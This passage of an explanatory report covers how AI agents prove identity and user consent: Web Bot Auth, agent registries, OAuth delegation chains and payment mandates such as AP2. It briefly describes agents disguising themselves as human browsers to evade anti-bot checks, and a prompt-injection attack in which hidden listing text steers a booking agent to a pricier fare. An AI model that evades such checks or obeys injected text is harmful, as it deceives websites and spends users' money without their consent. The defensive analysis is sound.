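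Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key, which would mean telling every website at once to reject it. An operator has no list of the websites that hold copies of its directory and no channel for contacting them. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster. These limit how long a thief can use copied signatures, but a thief who has the key can sign new requests with new times. An operator could reduce the delay by letting websites keep its directory for an hour instead of a day, but they would then have to fetch it more often.

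Routine key changes are much easier. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with it, and later removes the old one. The address stays the same, so websites still recognise the agent and its record carries over.

### Which operators sign

By late August 2025, Cloudflare had included ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's agent that works in a remote browser, in the first group of agents it recognised by their signatures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents published in February 2026, found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests, and that it signed all of them. Six of the 30 instead presented themselves as ordinary browsers such as Chrome, using home or local network addresses. One product, BrowserUse, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

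Amazon supports signing in Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies build and run agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the security company HUMAN had begun verifying signatures from AgentCore's browser. According to Rijo, Amazon signs with a key for the whole service and plans separate keys for its customers.

Google published instructions for websites on 4 May 2026 in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, its name for certain agents on its own machines, and tells websites to keep checking names and network addresses as well. It is cautious because the draft may change and because websites have spent decades building systems around the older checks. Google also suggests that websites avoid delays by answering a request immediately, checking the signature afterwards, and acting against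 the sender's later requests if the check fails.

Meta began signing requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, according to Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). He saw signatures on some requests from Muse and from Meta-WebIndexer, a crawler that indexes pages for search. The number of signed requests was growing but still "relatively small". At the end of October, Meta's public documentation for website owners described only how to check network addresses.

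No company appears to have published the share of agent requests that carry a signature, but figures for individual agents allow a rough estimate. In *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, Rijo (2026) reports that in October 2026, HUMAN counted 59% of agent requests to the websites it protects as coming from Meta's Muse and 15.9% from ChatGPT Agent. If ChatGPT Agent still signs everything, at least about 16% of these requests carried a signature. If Meta signed everything as well, the share would be about 75%, so Meta's decision affects the share more than all the adoption so far.

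The signed share may have fallen in the month Meta began signing. ChatGPT Agent's share was 28.5% in September. Its traffic grew by 44% in October, but Muse's nearly quadrupled.

More companies can verify signed requests than consistently send them. Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and DataDome verify them for their customers, and Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment schemes that also use signed requests.

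### Requests without a signature

Most web requests carry no signature, including those from people's browsers. Meunier and Major write that a website receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". The sender may be a person, a harmless program or an attacker. The draft gives websites no grounds for treating a missing signature as a sign of evasion, but each website can still decide which requests it serves.

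Meta currently signs only some of Muse's requests, so a genuine request may arrive without a signature. A website that treated every unsigned request as fake would turn away real customers. Segura concludes that websites still need to examine the visitor's browser to recognise the unsigned requests.

The rule also means that signing cannot expose an agent that is trying to pass as a person. Such an agent doesn't sign its requests, so the website has to rely on hidden scores and puzzles again. Operators that identify their agents honestly may even be at a disadvantage. Cloudflare's own remote browser, Browser Rendering, signs its requests, but Lee writes in *The age of agents* that it always receives a score of 1, which on Cloudflare's scale means certainly automated. A website that blocks low scores will refuse it unless the owner has made an exception for signed agents. Operators will have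 more reason to sign if websites treat recognised agents better than unrecognised ones.

### Agent cards and registries

Verifying a signature gives a website an address, which the website's owner may not recognise. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a description of each agent, called an *agent card*. Guerreiro and Meunier work for Cloudflare, and Kirazci works for Amazon.

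The card is a small, machine-readable file that can give the agent's name, a contact address, the purpose of its visits and the location of its keys. It can also state whether a user starts the agent's requests or the agent crawls on its own, and which robots.txt rules the agent follows. The sample card in the June 2026 draft describes a bot that looks for cat pictures, with an expected rate of ten requests a second on average and a hundred at most. Some details are unfinished, including the format for telling an agent to slow down.

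The operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator can put false information in it. A website can still compare the card with the agent's behaviour. If the card states a limit of a hundred requests a second and the agent sends a thousand, the website's owner knows that the card is wrong and has an address for complaints.

Websites can find these cards through a *registry*, a plain text file with one address on each line. Anyone can host a registry on a public file server or on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and its owner can restrict access. Websites can use someone else's registry, keep their own list, or add an agent by hand after its operator contacts them. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious people may submit entries for things they don't own, so a website still has to check the signatures. An entry proves no more about an agent's conduct than the signature does, unless the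 registry's operator has examined the agent.

### Who decides which agents get in

Cloudflare examines agents before it lists them. On 28 August 2025 it launched a "signed agents" category for agents that individual users direct. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. According to Lee, the agent's platform must sign its requests and comply with Cloudflare's policy, and the operator applies through a form. Cloudflare publishes a directory of the agents it accepts, and Lee announced that Cloudflare's larger customers would be able to set one rule for all signed agents.

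In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Balázs Nemethi (2025) objects that this makes Cloudflare the judge of which agents the web accepts. Nemethi supports signing itself but criticises the conditions for getting on Cloudflare's lists, which include an application and a minimum amount of traffic. Cloudflare also removes agents whose traffic goes quiet. A new agent may need a listing before websites let it in, but it can't build up the traffic required for a listing while they keep it out. Nemethi calls this both "quality control for paying customers" and gatekeeping, and argues for a neutral directory.

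Cloudflare has since changed how it lists agents. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes BotBase, a directory of known bots and agents, good and bad. To count as "verified", a bot must declare itself honestly and not abuse the trust it has earned. These criteria are easier to defend than a traffic threshold because small agents can meet them too. But Cloudflare still decides what counts as abuse, and it can withdraw the status.

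The reply to Nemethi is that Web Bot Auth does not require Cloudflare's approval. Any operator with a domain can publish a key, and any website can verify the signature. The registry format, which Cloudflare first published two months after Nemethi's article, lets anyone run a competing list. Filtering companies can also leave the final decision to their customers. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a system in which Akamai verifies the signature and adds the bot to its own directory, and the customer chooses whether to allow, delay, challenge or block it.

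This reply describes the protocol correctly but is weaker on what happens to a new agent. Rijo's explainer notes that operators must register their key directories with Cloudflare before their traffic counts as verified on its network. An agent can therefore follow every rule in the IETF draft and still be treated as an unrecognised bot when it visits a website behind Cloudflare.

Agents still need some vetting, because a signature doesn't show how they behave. Few website owners have time to investigate every agent themselves, so the owner of a small shop will probably accept whatever list the filtering company supplies. An open format gives that owner a real choice only if someone other than the filtering company vets agents and the company lets its customers use the resulting list.

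## Showing what the user has allowed

A signed request can show a calendar service which operator sent an agent, but not whether Maria, who owns the calendar, has given the agent access. In the parcel example, the clerk has now seen the courier's badge but still needs Maria's note.

The most common digital version of that note comes from OAuth, a nearly two-decade-old protocol that lets a user give one service limited access to their account on another. Anyone who has connected an outside application to their calendar has probably used it, as Flanagan notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026).

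### Why a password grants too much

Maria could give the agent her password. The agent could then do anything she can, including cancelling her meetings and perhaps locking her out by changing the password. The calendar service couldn't enforce any limits she had set for the agent, because it would not have received them. To revoke the agent's access, she would have to change the password, which would also cut off every other program that uses it.

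The service also can't detect that it is dealing with an agent, which can cause harm even when the agent behaves well. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it writes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have asked a person to review the video.

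### An OAuth grant for a calendar agent

With OAuth, the calendar company runs an *authorisation server*, which handles logins and issues tokens, alongside the server that holds the calendars. The operator has already registered the agent with the company and received an identifier for it. The rest goes like this:

1. **Request.** The agent opens a page from the authorisation server in Maria's browser. The page's address contains the agent's identifier and the permission the agent wants, called a *scope*, such as "read calendar".
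2. **Consent.** Maria logs in on that page, so the agent never sees her password. A consent screen shows her the agent's name and the scope, and she approves.
3. **Token.** The server sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works once. The agent exchanges the code for an *access token*, which might last an hour. It must also supply a secret whose fingerprint it sent with the first request, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
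4. **Call.** The agent asks for Thursday's events and attaches the token. The calendar server checks that the token is genuine, was meant for this service, has not expired and covers reading. It then returns the events.
5. **Refusal.** If the agent tries to delete a meeting, the calendar server refuses, because the scope doesn't cover writing.
6. **Revocation.** Maria opens the list of connected apps in her account and removes the agent.

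Revocation may not take effect at once. An agent often receives a second token, a refresh token, which it uses to obtain new access tokens while the user is away. Removing the agent cancels the refresh token, but the current access token can keep working if the calendar server checks tokens without contacting the authorisation server. If the agent obtained its access token at 10:00 and Maria removes the agent at 10:20, it could keep reading her calendar until the token expires at 11:00. The calendar server could prevent this by checking every request with the authorisation server, but that would add an extra message each time.

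The service can now tell that someone who was logged in to Maria's account approved this scope for software with this identifier, but not whether she read the consent screen or what she wanted the agent to do.

### Naming the agent as well as the user

When the agent calls the calendar directly, the calendar can usually identify the software that received the token. This is harder when other programs come between them. Suppose the agent calls a scheduling service, which calls the calendar with a token that names only Maria. The calendar's log will show that Maria read her own events. *AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to OAuth, which was designed for a user who is present to consent and one program calling one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents end up either replaying the user's token or giving the agent a key with far too much access.

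OAuth Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, provides a way to keep both names. A program sends the authorisation server a token for the user and a token for itself. The server returns a new token with an extra field called "act", for the actor:

| Field | Token that names only the user | Token that names both |
|---|---|---|
| sub (whose authority) | Maria | Maria |
| act (who is using it) | Absent | The scheduling agent |
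| scope | Read calendar | Read calendar |
| aud (who may accept it) | The calendar service | The calendar service |
| exp (when it expires) | 11:00 | 11:00 |

With the second token, the calendar service can apply stricter rules to the agent than to Maria. If the agent misbehaves, the service can block it without locking her out, and its log will record which of them took each action. The service still relies on the authorisation server to check the agent's identity properly.

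It also matters whether the name in the "act" field refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that standards writers have often failed to distinguish the two. If the field contains only "Muse", a service that finds one person's copy of Meta's agent behaving badly must block every copy or none. *AI-Auth*, a draft from February 2026, would treat each agent as a "workload", the standards term for a running program with its own identifier. It also requires systems to preserve the user's part in the request for access decisions and later audits.

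### Binding a token to a key

Ordinary access tokens are called *bearer tokens*. Flanagan compares them to cash, because whoever holds one can usually use it. A thief who finds the agent's token in a server log can read Maria's calendar until the token expires, and the service will record the agent as the reader.

The alternative is to tie the token to a key. Under an OAuth standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent generates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. For every call, the agent signs a short statement with its private key, and the calendar server checks that the signature matches the key identified in the token. A stolen token is useless without the private key, but a thief who has taken over the agent's machine can still use both.

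DPoP's signature covers the request's method and address, but not its contents. On 14 September 2026, the IETF's OAuth group devoted a meeting to a proposal to use HTTP Message Signatures instead, which can also cover the contents. Web Bot Auth builds on the same standard. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026) asked the group in *Cal for adoption* whether to adopt another draft, which would let an authorisation server announce that it requires DPoP. Key-bound tokens are available today, but many services still accept bearer tokens.

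### A credential for the delegation itself

In an ordinary OAuth grant, Maria's permission exists mainly as an entry in the calendar company's records. South and colleagues propose making it a signed document that the agent can carry from one service to another. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which a company known as an OpenID provider vouches for a user's identity. It uses three tokens:

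- The **user's ID token** is the same one that a website receives when someone logs in through a provider.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can and can't do, for example that it can't process video.
- The **delegation token** links the other two by including a fingerprint of each. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and can give an address where a service can check for revocation.

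Maria logs in to the provider, registers her agent there and signs the delegation token. The agent's operator could handle the registration in the background when she creates the agent. A service that receives the tokens checks with the provider that the user and agent are genuine, then checks that the delegation token refers to exactly this pair.

Most people have never signed a token, so a phone, a browser or the operator would have to hold Maria's key and sign when she presses a button. South and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as the provider. This would be convenient, but a service would have to trust the operator to identify the user. An operator that also held Maria's signing key could sign a permission she had never seen.

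South and colleagues acknowledge that this design has drawbacks. Maria might have to log in separately for each service, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The provider could also see which services her agent uses. As an alternative, they discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed documents that the holder can show without involving a provider each time, revealing only the necessary parts. But the software for these is less mature, and developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as revocation.

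A more detailed delegation token also reveals more about the user. South and colleagues suggest including a summary of the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. Flanagan worries about revealing this kind of information. An airline needs to know that an agent may buy a ticket, but not that the passenger has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview that their employer mustn't hear about.

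### When one agent passes work to another

An agent may hand part of a job to a second agent, which needs some of the first agent's authority. The basic rule is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have.

Let *G*₀ be the set of everything that the user allows the first agent to do, where each member is an action on a particular resource at a particular time. Let *G*₁ be what the first agent allows the second, *G*₂ what the second allows the third, and so on. Each grant must be a subset of the one before it:

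*G*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *G*ᵢ

The last agent in the chain may do only what every grant permits, so its effective authority *A* is the intersection of them all:

*A* = *G*₀ ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ

Suppose Maria lets an agent read and write her calendar until Friday. The agent asks a second agent to look for free hours and lets it read the calendar until Tuesday.

| | Read | Write | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's grant to the first agent | Yes | Yes | Friday |
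| First agent's grant to the second | Yes | No | Tuesday |
| What the second agent may do | Yes | No | Tuesday |

If the second agent tries to read the calendar on Wednesday, the service refuses, while the first agent can still read and write for two more days. Here the intersection is the same as the last grant, as it always is when every agent follows the rule. If the first agent instead carelessly writes "read until Sunday", a strict service will reject the grant because it isn't a subset of Maria's, while a service that computes the intersection will allow reading until Friday. Neither service will let the second agent read the calendar on Saturday.

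The same formula covers revocation. When Maria withdraws her permission, *G*₀ becomes empty, and so does every intersection that includes it. But the service has to find out about the withdrawal, and an agent may have more than one source of authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system that tracks every route by which an agent received its access. If Maria and a colleague have each let the same agent read a team calendar, the agent keeps its access after Maria withdraws, because the colleague's grant still stands.

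Requiring each grant to be a subset of the one it came from does not limit total spending. If a user lets an agent spend $5, the agent can give ten other agents a limit of $1 each. Each grant is a valid subset, but together they permit $10. To prevent this, some system has to keep a running total and check each request against it. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents design tracks budgets this way, but its guarantee holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time.

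Ordinary OAuth tokens make it hard for a service to check the subset rule. An agent can't narrow its own token and has to ask the authorisation server for a new one. The new token may list the earlier agents in nested "act" fields, but under Token Exchange, a service must base its decision only on the latest agent. The list also doesn't show what permissions each agent passed on. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft, raises this problem for agents that work across companies. A company that receives a request can't verify from the token that the permissions were narrowed, and often has to trust the policy of an issuer it has no agreement with.

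### A token that records the whole chain

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) describes and tests a token that a service can check without contacting the issuer. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds the token from signed blocks, and each agent that passes on authority adds a block.

In Prakash's example, a person asks a coordinating agent to research a topic. The person's system signs the first block of a token, which allows searching and email, up to $5, for 30 minutes. The coordinating agent adds a block that allows a specialist agent only to search, up to $1, and records the reason as "research query: climate policy trends". The specialist then sends the token to a search tool. The tool fetches the public keys, verifies every signature and checks the request against the limits in every block, so the specialist couldn't use the same token to send email.

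When the specialist finishes the work, it can add a block that records the cost and a fingerprint of the result. The specialist signs this block itself, so by default nobody else has confirmed the result.

Checking the chain takes very little time. Prakash tested chains with up to five handovers, and the longest took at most 0.745 milliseconds to verify. Each handover added between 340 and 380 bytes to the token. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash directing two agents, the protocol took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. The tests ran on a single computer, so the figures exclude network delays, and the Gemini test had only ten runs. But signature checks are so much faster than AI models that network delays are unlikely to change the conclusion.

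The security results need more care. Prakash made 100 attempts at each of six attacks, with these results:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Passing authority on too many times | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Passing authority on without a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
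| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

The 600 attempts are closer to six tests, because repeating an attack against the same fixed rule adds little evidence. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that AIP introduced. An ordinary signed token has no limit on handovers and no field for a reason, so it could hardly have enforced either rule. Prakash did not compare AIP with a full OAuth system and lists that as future work.

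The tests show that software can enforce the subset rule with little overhead. Prakash acknowledges that an agent can still misuse permissions it has, and that a thief can reuse a copied token until it expires. The first version has no working revocation system and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour.

### Where the standards stand

There are many proposals. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit one, and most never become standards. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, a participant, asked in June how the group should choose among the drafts on AI when there was "too much for one person to read".

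Some drafts try to combine what already exists. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, brings together OAuth extensions for evidence of consent, access policies and chains of agents. The draft will expire on 7 January 2027 unless they renew it.

At the IETF meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, the OAuth group held a joint session with the workload identity group, which works on credentials for running programs. They were still discussing whether an OAuth identifier refers to the software or to one copy of it. According to IETF meeting notes, the people writing the workload group's credential draft had told colleagues in July that only details remained and that they aimed to finish before San Francisco.

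Work on recording what agents did with their permissions is at an earlier stage. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, argue that an agent's authority changes as it works, hands over tasks and consults people, so a useful record has to follow those changes across every service involved. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) shows that the organisation turned down a request for a session on the subject on 6 July. The session took place in November, but according to its agenda it was not a working group and presentations of technical solutions were not allowed. Half an hour went to open discussion of what a future group should cover.

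The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is further along. It gives agents a common way to call tools such as calendars and databases. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but the specification directs services that implement it to use OAuth. id4all's *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* reports that the November 2025 version also requires a service to check that a token was meant for it. Without this check, a malicious tool could use a token it had received to access another service. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six further changes in the July 2026 version, including some for long-running agents.

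Services may not follow a specification, even a good one. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which examined about 2,000 MCP servers and found that none authenticated their callers. That scan predates the newer rules, so authentication may have improved since.

In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on a proposed project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to their agents. The aim was practical guidance rather than a new protocol.

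### What "write calendar" leaves out

None of these standards solves the hardest problem, which is that permissions are much broader than what people mean to allow. Suppose Maria asks her agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week. The calendar service offers one scope for reading and one for writing, so the agent asks for "write calendar" and she approves. The agent can now change or delete every event in her calendar, although she only meant to let it move one.

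If the agent deletes a board meeting by mistake, every check in this section will still pass. The token is genuine, it names both Maria and the agent, the agent holds the right key, and the write scope covers deleting events. Zhou and Zhang criticise MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, for standardising only coarse scopes like this one.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the one-word scope with a structured description. For Maria, this could name the dentist appointment and the days the agent may move it to. id4all gives a business example: an agent may read last quarter's purchases, but only those of large corporate customers and only for the next four hours, to study why customers leave. The service can enforce the first three limits because it holds the records and has a clock, but it can't enforce the purpose because it doesn't control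 what the agent does with the data.

These descriptions work only if the service can enforce them. A calendar that distinguishes only between reading and writing can't limit an agent to one appointment, however precise the token is. Every service would have to decide which distinctions matter to its users and build checks for them.

Users often can't be precise in advance either. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover what it needs only after it has started. When Maria asks for lunch with a colleague, she and the agent might not know that the only suitable hour requires moving another meeting. The agent may also have several ways to do the job, with different consequences. In Zhou and Zhang's main example, an assistant prepares a report from confidential records. It can process them on the user's own system or send them to an outside service, and permission to read the records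 doesn't settle whether it may send them.

The agent could start with a narrow permission and ask for more when it needs it. *AI Identity* describes a standard called CIBA that allows this while the user is away from the agent. The authorisation server sends the request to another device, such as Maria's phone, and she approves it there. But if an agent asks too often, people start approving requests without reading them, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". An agent that asks less often may do something important without asking.

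South and colleagues would instead let users state the limits in their own words and have an AI model turn them into exact rules. In their example, a user allows an agent to read and write in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in any financial ones. The model looks through the folders and writes a rule that lists the project's folders and excludes one called "financials2023". The user corrects the rule if necessary and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces it, so the limits hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or a web page misleads it.

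They apply the same idea to chains of agents. When a project management agent asks an accounting agent for figures, the accounting agent replies with the exact access it thinks the request involves, such as two named columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This addresses a problem with the subset rule, which is that a service can compare two grants only if both describe permissions in the same terms, and two companies rarely do. However, if the first agent gives the approval, no person sees how the accounting agent interpreted the request.

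Limits on folders and datasets are much easier to enforce than limits on tasks. A computer can check whether a file is in a folder, but not whether a draft counts as "a financial report". South and colleagues therefore rely on rules about resources and treat instructions about tasks as guidance. Their approach suits the project folders better than the dentist appointment, where the agent needs access to the calendar and the limits have to cover what it does there.

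The translation can also go wrong. The model might miss a financial folder with an uninformative name, and a user who skims a long list of rules might not notice. An attacker might trick the model into writing a rule that allows too much. New folders may appear after the user has approved the list. South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future work, so their design is plausible but untested.

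Another approach keeps the broad token away from the agent. In SUDP, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, an intermediary holds the user's credentials and carries out only the exact operation the user approved. Maria would approve moving the appointment to Tuesday at 10:00, and the intermediary would make only that change. This protects her even if the calendar offers only broad scopes. However, the calendar service still receives a token that allows any change, so its operator learns nothing more about what she wanted and has to trust an intermediary it may never have heard of.

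The difference between the scope and the intention could also decide who bears the loss when an agent goes too far. South and colleagues discuss the legal doctrine of *apparent authority*, under which a person can be bound by an agent's acts if others reasonably believed that the person had allowed them. Lawyers developed it for human agents, and it is uncertain how courts will apply it to software. If they do apply it, a service that acted on Maria's "write calendar" token would have a good argument that she should bear the loss, even though she had asked the agent to move only one appointment.

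## Consent to one purchase or booking

A payment is usually harder to undo than a meeting an agent deletes by mistake, and it involves a seller, a bank and a card network, none of which can see what the user asked for. When a customer tells their bank that they never agreed to a purchase, the bank may take the money back from the seller (a *chargeback*). A seller that has already delivered can lose both the goods and the payment. A token with the scope "make payments" would be weak evidence against the customer's claim, because it wouldn't show that they agreed to buy this item at this price at this time.

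Suppose it is Wednesday 9 December 2026, and a traveller tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon "next Friday" for at most 300 euros. The agent finds a seat for 280 euros. If the traveller is still looking at the screen, they can approve that exact flight. Otherwise, the agent needs permission that the traveller gave before it found the flight.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles both cases with *mandates*, signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords, is now turning it into a standard. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has two kinds of mandate. The *Checkout Mandate* goes to the seller and covers what the agent is buying. The *Payment Mandate* goes to the companies that move the money and covers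 the amount, the payee and the card. Either can be *closed*, applying to one finished order, or *open*, setting limits for an order that doesn't exist yet.

### Approving the flight at checkout

AP2 involves three parties besides the agent and the airline. The *credential provider*, such as the traveller's digital wallet, decides whether to release a means of payment. The *payment processor* charges the card for the airline. The *trusted surface* is a consent screen, which AP2 requires to run on ordinary software rather than an AI model. The agent drafts the mandates but may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence, so a separate program must show them to the traveller.

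With the traveller present, the booking goes like this:

1. The agent puts the flight in a basket. The airline signs a description of the order, including the price, and so commits itself to the sale.
2. The agent asks the wallet which cards are available, chooses one and drafts both mandates.
3. The consent screen shows the drafts to the traveller. They approve, for instance by face recognition, and the screen signs the two closed mandates.
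4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with the order it signed and asks its processor to charge the card.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The airline and the processor then each issue a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the airline's signed order. If a thief steals the Payment Mandate and attaches it to a different order, the fingerprints won't match and the payment will fail.

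Either the traveller or the agent's operator may control the key that signs for the traveller. In one arrangement, a company such as a bank issues the traveller a digital credential, and the consent screen signs with it. In the other, the operator runs the consent screen and signs with its own key, so the airline relies on the operator's statement that the traveller agreed. This is simpler because the traveller needs no credential, but every seller must decide whether to trust each operator.

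Mandates are least useful when the traveller is present. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose, since the traveller sees the final order either way.

### Permission given in advance

A traveller who wants an agent to book a flight while they sleep first signs two open mandates. The agent has to tell them its interpretation of what they want to buy, and they approve the purchase limits on the consent screen. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so no other program can use them. When the agent finds a suitable fare, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them alongside the open ones. The airline and the wallet then check that the order is within the limits.

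| Document | Who signs if the traveller is present | Who signs if the traveller is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Nobody; not needed | Consent screen, before the traveller leaves |
| Open Payment Mandate | Nobody; not needed | Consent screen, before the traveller leaves |
| The order | Airline, at checkout | Airline, at checkout |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Consent screen, after the traveller approves the flight | Agent, after it finds a fare |
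| Closed Payment Mandate | Consent screen, after the traveller approves the flight | Agent, after it finds a fare |

The open mandates in the documentation's samples last an hour. An overnight search needs a longer mandate, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish.

The limits suit a pair of shoes better than a flight. Version 0.2 defines only two for the Checkout Mandate, the permitted sellers and the acceptable items. The Payment Mandate has more, but they all concern money:

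| What the traveller wants | How an open mandate can express it |
|---|---|
| At most 300 euros | A maximum amount |
| One of two airlines | A list of permitted sellers and payees |
| Payment by Thursday night | A latest payment date |
| A flight to Lisbon on the right day | Only as a list of acceptable flights, by identifier |
| Arrival before dinner | No standard limit |

The agent can work around the missing travel date by listing every suitable flight before the traveller goes to bed, but it then can't buy a seat on a flight the airline adds overnight. Developers can also define new limits, such as a latest arrival time, but a mandate fails if the airline's software doesn't recognise every limit in it. The airline can then ask the traveller to approve the exact flight, which defeats the purpose of delegating the purchase.

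The documentation is inconsistent about how to write even the 300-euro maximum. It defines the amount as a whole number of cents, so the agent should write 30000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the agent wrote the amount in cents and the wallet interpreted it as euros, the wallet would accept a fare of up to 30,000 euros.

The maximum appears in the Payment Mandate, which normally goes to the wallet and the payment processor. The airline therefore doesn't learn that the traveller would have paid another 20 euros, unless it processes its own payments.

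AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. It treats the agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined how well this works in version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

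The mandates don't protect anything the agent reads before it drafts them, so an attacker doesn't have to forge a signature. A travel site might hide text in its listings claiming that the 280-euro seat has gone and only a 299-euro one remains. The agent would then draft a mandate for 299 euros, and every signature on it would be valid. The traveller's limit keeps the loss to 19 euros. It wouldn't stop an attack that steered the agent to a useless flight for 280 euros, but the list of acceptable flights would if it excluded that flight.

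### Registered agents and limited payment credentials

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay first address which agents a seller should deal with, which AP2 does not settle. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains Cloudflare's part in both. The agent's developer registers it with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key in its own directory. The agent then signs its requests with Web Bot Auth and adds a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying. Each signature must also include a nonce. Cloudflare rejects any nonce it has seen recently, a check it doesn't make on ordinary signed requests.

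A seller can also use the schemes to link an agent to a particular customer and tell the agent how to pay. One option is a network token, which replaces the card number. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), Mastercard lets only registered agents pay and requires them to use these tokens.

Registration with a card network is more reassuring than a key on an unfamiliar domain, but the signature still doesn't show that the traveller agreed to a 280-euro flight on 11 December. Birch similarly objects that registration doesn't provide portable proof of whom the agent acts for or what that person has authorised. Mastercard's separate Verifiable Intent project is meant to trace an agent's actions back to the customer's explicit consent.

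OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after AP2. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects an AI service directly to a seller's checkout and to a single payment system, Stripe's. The seller receives a payment credential called a SharedPaymentToken, which limits what the seller can charge. The token is evidence of the traveller's consent only if the seller trusts the service that obtained that consent.

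| Scheme | What it proves | To whom | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | The user approved this order, or limits that cover it | The seller, wallet, card network and payment processor | The company that issued the user's credential, or the agent's operator |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A registered agent sent this request to browse or to pay | The seller or its filtering company | Visa |
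| Agent Pay | A registered agent sent this request to browse or to pay | The seller or its filtering company | Mastercard |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The seller has a limited credential that it can charge | The seller | Stripe, as the payment company |

The schemes can work together. An airline might use Visa's scheme to decide whether to let an agent onto its site, and a mandate to check what the traveller allowed the agent to buy.

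The card schemes have been rolled out further than AP2. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent purchases across Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 banks and sellers including the travel site lastminute.com, and that Mastercard has enabled all its European card issuers. Neither figure measures how many purchases agents make. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider process of buying through an agent, offers AP2 mandates as an optional extension. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that they are active only if both the seller and the agent's platform support them.

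### Using the same consent twice

Like a copied token, a copied mandate can be presented again, even if no one has stolen it. If the airline's server is slow to reply, for example, the agent may treat its request as failed and resend it, and the traveller could be charged twice for one flight.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested this problem in a simulation. The researchers, who work at eBay, wrote two programs for checking mandates. The baseline checked only the signature and the expiry time, which was all they thought AP2 required. Their own program added two checks:

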